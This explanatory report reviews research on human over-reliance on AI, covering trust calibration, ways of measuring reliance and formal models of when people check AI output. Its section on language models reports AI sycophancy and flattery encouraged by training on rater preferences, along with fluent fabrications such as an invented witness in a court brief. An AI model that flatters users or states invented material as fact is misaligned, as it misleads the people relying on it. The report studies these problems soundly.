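# How AI capability and human-likeness affect users' over-reliance

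## What over-reliance is and why it might grow as AI improves

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or giving the system work it cannot do well. Engineers and psychologists studied the same failure in pilots and ships' crews long before chatbots existed, and the field has grown as people have started using chatbots in medicine, law, programming and private life. Researchers disagree about whether better AI will solve the problem or make it worse.

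A case from New Mexico shows what over-reliance ordinarily looks like. In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder. He gave ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons said he had not understood how much AI can "hallucinate", or present invented material as fact. He had the transcript, and searching it for the witnesses' names would probably have exposed the error in a minute.

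Errors of this kind can also spread beyond the person using the AI. West Midlands Police in England used intelligence about a football match that never took place to help justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans. The chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI, then apologised and attributed the fictitious match to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). People who later relied on the intelligence had accepted an AI's output, apparently without knowing it.

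### Reliance, trust and calibration

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance, which is adopting an output that is wrong or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. Aarons arguably did both, since he delegated a job that required strict fidelity to a record and then filed the result unchecked. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects output that is right or doesn't use the system where it would have helped. Reliance is a neutral term for what a person does with AI output, so a programmer who accepts insecure code from an assistant has over-relied regardless of how they felt about the tool.

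Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Drawing on social psychology, they argued that beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, so they may rely on a system they do not fully trust. For example, a lawyer with a deadline may file a summary that he half doubts. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

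Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task at hand. Lee and See drew this as a graph of a person's trust against the machine's capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which can leave a useful machine idle. They also defined resolution as how precisely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to particular functions. A person who trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Someone with specific trust might rely on an assistant's translations but doubt its arithmetic. As AI becomes more capable, trust may rise at the same pace, lag behind, or overshoot.

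Using an AI system repeatedly may not teach people how much to trust it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied 418 people in the United Kingdom using "explainable" AI, which shows grounds for its output. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how dependable that prediction was, and a map of the regions that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust and estimated the prediction's accuracy, but over the 15 cases their ratings did not move steadily closer to the system's real performance. The researchers tried five ways of introducing the system, and only one reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. That introduction showed people that slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction a great deal. Calibration was hard in this study because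 participants never learned the true diagnoses, but many people who ask a chatbot about something they do not know are in the same position.

Over-reliance also differs from dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a single instance, and dependence as a pattern in which the system gradually replaces a person's judgement and practice. Either can occur without the other. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a study in which, after some months of performing colonoscopies with an AI's help, clinicians detected tumours at a rate 6% lower than before. They may have lost practice without ever accepting a wrong answer from the AI.

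### What language models add

Much of the present concern is about language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text a small piece at a time. Developers usually then train the model on human feedback. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in 2023, describes this process. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, and they rank several of its outputs from best to worst. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in a further round of training.

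The training procedure therefore rewards answers that raters prefer, which are not always true. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that this kind of training can amplify sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Users can easily over-rely on a sycophantic answer because it confirms what they already believed.

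Engagement is a commercial term for how often, how long and how persistently people use a product. Heavy use doesn't prove over-reliance, since a student can spend hours with an accurate tutor without adopting any false beliefs. But some features that bring people back, such as flattery, may also make them less critical.

### Capability and human-likeness

Capability and human-likeness are distinct properties of AI systems, though public discussion tends to conflate them. Capability is how well a system performs tasks without human help or correction. Human-likeness is how closely its language, voice, manner or appearance resembles a person's. A related term, anthropomorphism, refers to the user's attribution of human traits to the machine. Some familiar systems have much more of one property than the other.

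| | Little human-likeness | Much human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | A chess engine, which beats any human player and outputs only moves and numerical evaluations | A current AI assistant, which writes, programs and analyses in friendly conversational prose |
| Low capability | A plain calculator, which performs a few operations and displays digits | A chatty but weak bot, which keeps up warm small talk and gives unreliable answers |

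People rarely over-rely on calculators because calculators, though limited, are almost never wrong at what they do. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that losing speed in mental arithmetic causes little alarm because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models affect much broader skills, such as critical reasoning and writing, and are not yet reliably correct across them. Over-reliance therefore depends on how reliable a system is at the tasks people bring to it. A system can become more capable without becoming more reliable in this sense if people respond to each improvement by bringing it harder tasks.

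Human-likeness may have its own effects. Research reviewed by Lee and See found that people respond to computers socially, in ways that resemble their responses to human collaborators. The phrasing of a program's advice, rather than its quality, affected which users it appealed to. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones.

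New models in products are usually both more capable and more human-like in conversation, so comparing users before and after a release cannot show which change altered their behaviour. The two properties also overlap in fluent prose, which is both a capability and a human trait. Ibrahim and colleagues see a particular danger in this fluency, because users may mistake polished style for reliability, and a model states its fabrications as fluently as its facts.

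### From autopilots to chatbots

In their 1997 study of automation, Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automatic systems into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means over-reliance, which can lead people to fail to monitor the system or to make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting a system that could have helped. They said it is commonly caused by false alarms, which often happen because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider how rare the real event was. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for its operators. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so operators are not solely to blame for over-reliance.

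Physical accidents motivated this research. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See contrast these cases with paper mills where some operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

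In 2015, the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave under-reliance its own name, "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations from an algorithm or avoid using it at all. Experiments on AI advice multiplied around 2020. Many borrowed a format from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In the AI experiments, the advisor was typically a program that predicted a label, so each recommendation was either right or wrong, and participants either accepted or rejected it.

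Language models fit that format badly. An answer may be fluent and factually accurate but have a gap in its logic, or it may argue for two options without choosing one. A user may reject an answer's conclusion but keep its framing. Questions about careers or relationships may have no agreed right answer against which to judge a user's reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the few experiments on language models had concentrated on true-or-false judgements of factual statements, which are much simpler than most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

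### Two opposing expectations

One view is that over-reliance will fade as AI improves, because users will encounter fewer wrong answers to accept. Before disputing this view, Ibrahim and colleagues explain that traditional cases of over-reliance would become increasingly rare with hypothetical "superhuman" AI that rarely makes mistakes. Developers do reduce errors. In 2023, OpenAI reported that its measures against hallucination had raised accuracy on factuality tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. As with a calculator, it is sensible not to check a nearly perfect tool, since redoing its work wastes time and may introduce mistakes. People also lose more by under-relying on better AI, so a campaign to make everyone more suspicious could do harm.

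The other view is that over-reliance gets worse as models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to see. OpenAI made this argument early: "Overreliance is a failure mode that likely increases with model capability and reach." The company reasoned that users become less likely to challenge or verify responses as mistakes get harder for the average person to detect and general trust in the model grows. It had already seen early signs of this in GPT-4, whose false statements were often more convincing than those of earlier models, either because of their authoritative tone or because accurate details surrounded them. Different training could soften the tone, but the accurate details are harder to address because they result from the model's improvement and nobody would want to remove them.

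It is also unclear whether a more modest manner would help. Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that hedging could itself encourage over-reliance, as users came to trust the model's cautious approach. OpenAI also thought that users might become less attentive to hedges over time.

Ibrahim and colleagues made the same argument in 2025, calling it a paradox that AI's errors become harder to detect as it becomes more capable, because its outputs look more convincing. They added that these systems will still need human oversight for legal and social reasons, so someone will still have to catch errors even when they are rare and hard to spot.

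Neither text offers much evidence for the prediction. OpenAI says only that over-reliance "likely" grows, and gives no measurement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2021 paper, which predates ChatGPT, and acknowledge a general lack of empirical evidence about over-reliance on language models, partly because there are few valid ways to measure it. They conclude that advancing capability makes measurement more essential, which is a weaker claim than that over-reliance will grow. OpenAI also mentions "reach", which makes its prediction harder to interpret. Ten times as many users will accept roughly ten times as many errors even if nobody's behaviour changes, so that kind of growth would not show whether capability makes individuals less careful.

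The two expectations can both be partly right. Errors may become rarer while each remaining error becomes more likely to go unnoticed. Whether the total number of unnoticed errors rises or falls then depends on which change is faster. The harm also depends on which tasks people hand over and how serious the unnoticed errors are, since an invented witness in a murder appeal matters more than a great many misspelt names.

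Three questions follow. The first is whether people accept more or fewer of an AI's errors when it becomes more capable but its manner stays the same. The second is whether they accept more or fewer when it becomes more human-like but its capability stays the same. OpenAI already treated this as a separate matter in 2023, when it urged developers to avoid implying that the system is human and to consider how changes in its style, tone or perceived personality might affect users. The third is how gains in capability change companies' incentives. A company that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to train for whatever brings them back, and flattery may do that as well as accuracy does. Gains in capability might weaken that reason if customers come to pay for work done correctly, or strengthen it if a more capable model is also better at holding their attention.

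## How over-reliance is measured

Researchers have several ways to count the AI errors that people accept, and the choice of method can affect whether users of a better AI appear more careless or safer.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments use the judge-advisor format, in which a participant answers a question alone, sees some advice, and then gives a final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this format to study how people detect fake hotel reviews. Each of the 200 participants classified a review as genuine or fake, saw the AI's classification, and then kept or changed their first answer. They did this for 16 reviews without learning whether they had been right.

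Researchers need participants' initial answers to tell whether the AI's advice changed their minds. Someone who calls a review fake after the AI has done so may have followed the AI, or may have already thought it was fake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had participants answer before seeing the advice. This may make people look more careful than they usually are. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely less when they have to commit to their own judgement first, and people who use a chatbot at work often ask it before forming one.

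The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, also use the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

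If a person first guesses that a repair will take 40 minutes, the AI's estimate is 60, and the person settles on 55, the weight is 15 / 20, or 0.75. The person has moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the formula then divides by zero.

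None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. A person who always switches to the AI's answer has a switch fraction of 100%, regardless of how accurate the AI is.

### Separating good reliance from bad

Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two rates, which together describe how appropriate a person's reliance is:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
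- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always knew when to switch would score 100% on both AI reliance and self-reliance. In the hotel experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation scored about 30% for AI reliance and 72% for self-reliance, so they rejected most of the bad advice but also most of the good.

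Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues argue that AI advice that leads someone into a mistake is ethically different from advice that matches a mistake they would have made anyway. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 studies, counts both as over-reliance. Researchers using different conventions could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same people.

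Two further rates matter for understanding what happens as AI improves. The wrong-advice acceptance rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the user adopts. The undetected-error rate is the share of all the AI's outputs that are wrong and that the user adopts.

An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. A clerk answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. Alone, she would get 70 right, and the AI gets 80 right. They disagree on 30 questions. The AI is right on 20 of these, and she is right on the other 10. She follows the AI on 17 of the 20 where it is right and on 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. Where they agree, she keeps her answer, including on 10 questions that both get wrong.

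| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 92 of 100 final answers match the AI's | 92% |
| Switch fraction | 22 switches in 30 disagreements | 73% |
| Relative AI reliance | 17 switches in 20 cases where only the AI was right | 85% |
| Relative self-reliance | 5 answers kept in 10 cases where only she was right | 50% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers adopted | 75% |
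| Undetected-error rate | 15 wrong answers adopted out of 100 answers | 15% |

The 75% includes ten errors she would have made without the AI. If a researcher counts only the cases where she started with the right answer, she accepted half of the wrong advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of over-reliance confuses following the AI too often with following it about as often as one should but on the wrong occasions. This leads to contradictory readings of the same experiment. When people with an AI's help do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little, but researchers often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

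Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. Suppose the clerk had enough information to settle every disagreement correctly. An ideal decision-maker in her place would follow the AI on 20 questions and score 90. She follows it on 22 and scores 82. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 22 times would score 88. So she loses 2 points by following the AI too often (reliance loss) and 6 by following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could add to the better of the two scores, here 90 − 80 = 10, which gives losses of 0.2 and 0.6.

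The distinction affects what to do about over-reliance. A general warning to trust the AI less might recover the clerk's 2 points, but to recover the other 6 she needs help telling its good answers from its bad ones. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that people followed the AI too often but lost far more by failing to tell when it was right. Under their method, following the AI too often doesn't count as a loss if the person would have done equally badly alone. The method's weakness is that the ideal score is hard to estimate. When every case is a different piece of text, no case repeats to show how likely the AI is to be right, so Guo and colleagues can only put upper and lower bounds on the score.

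### When fewer errors meet more acceptance

The undetected-error rate equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the wrong-advice acceptance rate, so it can fall even as acceptance rises if the AI makes fewer errors. In a hypothetical example, two models each give 1,000 answers. The weaker model is wrong 20% of the time and its users accept half of its errors, which leaves 100 undetected errors. The stronger model is wrong 4% of the time and its users accept 90% of its errors, which leaves 36. Over-reliance is therefore nearly twice as high with the stronger model if measured by the acceptance rate, but almost two-thirds lower if measured by undetected errors.

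The stronger model makes 40 errors per 1,000 answers, so however much users trust it, they cannot accept as many errors as the 100 they accepted from the weaker model. Wider use can undo this improvement. If people ask the stronger model 3,000 questions instead of 1,000, they accept 108 errors instead of 36. Higher stakes can also undo it. Suppose people used the weaker model for routine emails, where an undetected error costs $10 on average, and use the stronger one for contracts, where it costs $50. The weaker model's 100 accepted errors cost $1,000, while the stronger model's 36 cost $1,800. People may also ask the stronger model harder questions, which would raise its error rate above 4%. But wider use also brings more correct answers, so a larger total of accepted errors does not prove that people are worse off.

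The share of errors that users accept can also rise without users becoming less careful. Suppose half of the weaker model's 200 errors are obvious and half are subtle, and users catch all of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. They accept 50% of the errors. If developers then eliminate the obvious errors, users accept 100% of the rest, although they are behaving exactly as before. To measure carefulness, an experimenter has to show users of both models the same errors or record how much they check.

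Experimenters also need the AI to make enough errors for them to measure over-reliance. The classifier in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. People who see an AI err half the time may grow warier than people who see it err once in a hundred cases, so acceptance rates from such experiments may not apply to products that rarely fail.

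### Questionnaires about trust

Many researchers also ask people how much they trust the AI. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Ventura and colleagues used the 30-item Trust in AI Scale and also had people rate each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. These three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, so participants barely distinguished between concepts that researchers carefully separate.

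Self-reported trust only loosely predicts behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. People who trusted the AI more also used the underlying evidence less. One sceptical participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

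People can rely heavily on AI even when they don't trust it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. The researchers attribute this to social factors, which made the AI easier to turn to than a human expert. A trust questionnaire would have classed these students as cautious users. Such questionnaires can still help explain behaviour that researchers have recorded separately.

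### Conversations, partly right answers and open questions

Chatbots undermine the assumptions behind the older measures because a conversation often has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. A user may ask for a plan, object to half of it, request a revision and then rewrite the result, making it hard to tell which parts came from the user. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an early suggestion may anchor later decisions.

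Over-reliance is harder to measure when the AI's text is only partly correct. Agreement and switch fraction require a yes or no for the whole answer. Researchers can score smaller parts instead, but scoring each sentence may give a different result from scoring each claim.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies advice on personal and moral questions without a right answer. It measures which AI advisor people choose when the advisors' decisions and reasoning match the person's own to different degrees. This can show whether people prefer an advisor that agrees with them, but not how often they accept wrong advice, because nobody can mark the advice as wrong.

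A judge-advisor study can include a conversation between the participant's first and final answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each before answering again. The researchers recorded whether participants adopted the chatbot's position and how far their confidence moved towards it, so they could detect influence even when an answer didn't change. The method relies on each question having a correct option and on the experimenters choosing which option the chatbot argues for, neither of which is the case when someone asks for help with a cover letter.

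### Measures for open-ended work

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. One is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. A small distance between a chatbot's draft and the user's final version means the user kept most of the draft. But if a lawyer rewrote every sentence of a summary and left in an invented witness, the edit distance would be large, and the lawyer would seem to have relied little on the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues would also measure similarity in meaning, which can detect claims that the user reworded but kept. Neither measure shows whether the text was right.

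For longer conversations, one suggestion is to score the influence of each turn and track how much the user adopts over a whole session. Researchers could do this with ordinary chat logs, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that these logs show what users say next and reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. A user who stops writing after a wrong answer may have believed it or given up on the chatbot.

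Planted errors solve part of this problem, because the researcher knows in advance which statements are false. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot built on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They inserted plausible falsehoods into the chatbot's replies and measured how much of this material influenced the final work. Participants could check the replies using common sense for the ranking, the article for the summary, and a web search for the trip. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using planted errors to plot how often people rely on answers against how often the answers are correct, which would show whether reliance tracks accuracy.

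Liu and colleagues also recorded checking behaviour and other actions, including scrolling, copying, pasting and switching to another window. These records help explain a bad result, because researchers can use them to tell whether a user pasted a reply unread or examined it and was still misled. Ibrahim and colleagues treat heavy reliance with little checking as a possible sign of over-reliance, even when the answers are right. But people can check an answer in their heads, which leaves no record, and some visible checking is weak. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, several heavily reliant users hesitated, asked the same chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted its falsehood. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so the tasks required some reliance.

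### Judging reliance by its outcome

When a question has no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by what happens to the user afterwards. They define reliance on the AI as appropriate if the user achieves the desired outcome, and as over-reliance if not. A user under-relies if they fail without the AI and could have succeeded only by relying on it. For advice about a career or a relationship, researchers might have to wait weeks for the outcome, and they might measure the user's well-being as well as whether the user reached a goal.

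Grading reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right is a poor way to judge an individual decision, because a bad outcome can follow from sensible reliance. Fok and Weld (2023) raise this problem in *In Search of Verifiability*. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had bad luck. They also imagine an AI giving identical advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this measure a lender who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases beforehand. Carelessness can also count as appropriate reliance, as when a lawyer files an unchecked summary that happens to be accurate, and wins.

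Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should follow the AI, and doing so is still appropriate on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. By this standard, some of what researchers count as over-reliance is reasonable behaviour. People who accept 90% of a very accurate model's wrong answers have not necessarily been careless.

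Someone still has to work out what to expect, and Fok and Weld point out that the answer depends on the information used, which might be the AI's overall record or knowledge of the particular situations in which it fails. For much personal advice, there is no such record. Researchers can still learn from outcomes there if they compare groups instead of judging single cases. If they gave AI career advice to a randomly chosen half of a large group, and that half fared worse than the other half, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation.

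### Tests that score the model

Developers can test a model more cheaply without involving users. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces AnthroBench, a Google DeepMind benchmark that automatically scores AI systems for 14 kinds of human-like behaviour. It uses conversations of several turns because such behaviour often emerges only as a conversation goes on. Evaluators could similarly score replies that encourage dependence, such as those that urge a user to keep talking. These scores help in comparing models, but they do not measure whether users accept more wrong answers as a result of the behaviour, and users may react differently to the same warm phrase.

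Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, measured reliance by the choices people made in a trivia game. Participants saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", with the answer hidden. They could rely on the AI or say they would look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. Conventional tests check only whether a model's expressions of confidence match its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on the same expressions to different degrees depending on the context, so two models that do equally well on a conventional test may lead users to behave quite differently. Hiding the answers isolates the effect of the wording, but it also meant that players could not notice when an answer looked wrong.

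## Formal models of why people check a better assistant less

Two research traditions predict that people will check a more reliable system less. Engineers who study automation attribute this to lapses in attention and practice, while economists model checking as a choice that weighs effort against benefit, so they disagree about whether checking less is a mistake.

### Complacency

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problems with having a person monitor a computer that controls a plant or an aircraft. Even highly motivated people cannot usefully watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

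Reliable automation also deprives operators of practice. Their manual skills and their recall of how the process behaves deteriorate without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one when taking over. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also pointed out that designers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge its decisions.

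In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot busy with navigation may neglect to monitor a reliable autopilot.

It is hard to call reduced monitoring a failure without knowing how much monitoring would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while doing other tasks. In data from earlier research, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have but improved over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent. The best schedule in this model is the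 same however reliable the automation is. The models below differ because they make the value of a check depend on how likely it is to find an error.

Generative AI has put many office workers in the operator's position. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from producing work to evaluating it, which leaves people with a weaker grasp of the material they have to judge. In the studies it reviews, programmers had trouble debugging generated code because they hadn't written it and so had no intuition about where the bug might be.

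### How a more precise AI can produce worse decisions

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a simple model of this problem before testing it on professional recruiters. A person must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad. The AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, with precision *a*. Good candidates' scores have probability density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores have density a·(1−s)^(a−1). When *a* is 1, every score is equally likely for both groups, so the score is useless. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

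If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with a particular score is good:

P(good | s) = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

With *a* at 2, this is *s*, so a candidate who scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of being good. With *a* at 3, the same score means an 84% chance. A more precise AI therefore makes the person surer about a candidate with a given score.

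The person can follow the AI or investigate. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and investigating costs *C* but always reveals the right answer. Investigating is therefore worth 1 − *C*, while following the AI is worth the probability that it is right. The person investigates only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the range is 20% to 80%, so the person investigates the candidate who scored 0.7 when *a* is 2 but not when *a* is 3.

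With *a* at 2, all scores are equally common overall, and the person skips the check when the score is below 0.2 or above 0.8, which happens in 40% of cases. In those cases the chance of a mistake ranges from 0 to 20% and averages 10%. The person and the AI together therefore make mistakes in 40% × 10% = 4% of all cases. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives these results:

| Precision *a* | AI's error rate alone | Cases left unchecked | Error rate in unchecked cases | Joint error rate | Share of the AI's errors accepted |
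|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | none unchecked | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 4.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% | 5% | 3.7% | 30% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 88% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 36% |

The joint error rate is the share of cases the person leaves unchecked multiplied by the AI's error rate in those cases. As the AI improves, the unchecked share rises and the error rate falls. At first the growth in unchecked cases has the larger effect, and the joint error rate rises to a peak of about 4.4% when *a* is near 2.3. After that, the person is already skipping most checks, so the unchecked share can grow only a little more, and the AI's increasing accuracy brings the joint error rate down. The share of the AI's errors that the person accepts increases with each row of the table, even where the joint error rate falls.

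These figures assume that investigation never fails, so an unaided person makes no mistakes and an AI that leads anyone to skip a check can only add errors. Dell'Acqua acknowledged this and argued that a more realistic model would keep the same tension, with accuracy dipping and then rising above where it started. A variation on the example supports this. If investigation gives the right answer 90% of the time and still costs 0.2, the person stops investigating once the AI is at least 70% likely to be right. Joint error at the four levels of precision is then 10%, 13%, 7.8% and 4.1%. Error still rises at first, but with a good enough AI it now falls well below the unaided person's 10%.

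Another result in the paper, that distrust of algorithms improves decisions, also assumes that checking is infallible. Someone who underestimates the AI checks more often, and infallible checks can only help. If checking is fallible, a person might replace a correct answer from the AI with a wrong one.

### Delegation, checking and sudden switches

Office workers can also do the task themselves and ignore the AI, and they can check its output more or less thoroughly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model both choices. A worker delegates a task to the AI with probability *d* and, after delegating, puts effort *s* into checking the result. The worker alone succeeds with probability p_w and the AI alone with probability p_a. If the AI has made an error, the worker spots it with probability φ(s) and redoes the task. The overall chance of success is then:

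success = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

The three terms cover tasks the worker does by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and tasks the AI gets wrong but the worker catches and repairs. Suppose the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who delegates everything and catches half the AI's errors succeeds 78% of the time (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75), which is better than either alone. If the worker catches no errors, success falls to 65%. A worker who delegates everything must catch about 38% of the AI's errors to do as well as working by hand. The formula leaves out cases where the worker changes a right answer to a wrong one, so it can overstate the benefit of checking.

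Huang and colleagues then define the verification surplus, which is what the worker gains from checking minus what it costs:

surplus = (1 − p_a)·[(b + ℓ)·p_w − C_w]·φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here *b* is the worker's benefit from success, ℓ the loss from failure, C_w the cost of doing the task by hand and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The term in square brackets is the value of catching one error, which is the chance of turning a failure into a success, minus the cost of redoing the task. The worker gains this value only when the AI has made an error, so it is multiplied by the AI's error rate, 1 − p_a. The cost of checking is not multiplied by the error rate, because the worker has to read a correct answer as carefully as a wrong one.

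In the paper's main illustration, b is 8 and ℓ is 6. If redoing the task costs 1, catching an error is worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 − 1 = 9.5. A check that would catch half the errors is worth about 1.7 when the AI is wrong 35% of the time, but only about 0.24 when it is wrong 5% of the time. If the check costs 0.5, the worker should check the weaker AI but not the stronger one.

The worker's payoff in this model is linear in *d*, so if delegating one task out of ten is an improvement, delegating all ten is a bigger one. The best choice is therefore to delegate always or never, and a tiny change in ability can switch the worker from one to the other. With the paper's values, a worker who could catch 41% of the AI's errors at full effort does every task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. A worker who could catch 42% delegates every task, checks with about three-quarters of full effort, and succeeds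 74.3% of the time. The second worker accepts slightly worse results, despite being better at catching errors, because delegating takes less work.

Improving the AI can cause the same kind of jump. One example is a worker who would catch only 17% of errors even at full effort. When the AI is right 67% of the time, this worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 69%, the saving in effort outweighs the lower accuracy, and the worker delegates everything without checking. The worker's success rate drops from 75% to 69% and recovers only once the AI reaches 75% accuracy. Good checkers can delegate and still catch enough errors to do better than they would by hand, so Huang and colleagues expect AI to widen the gap between workers.

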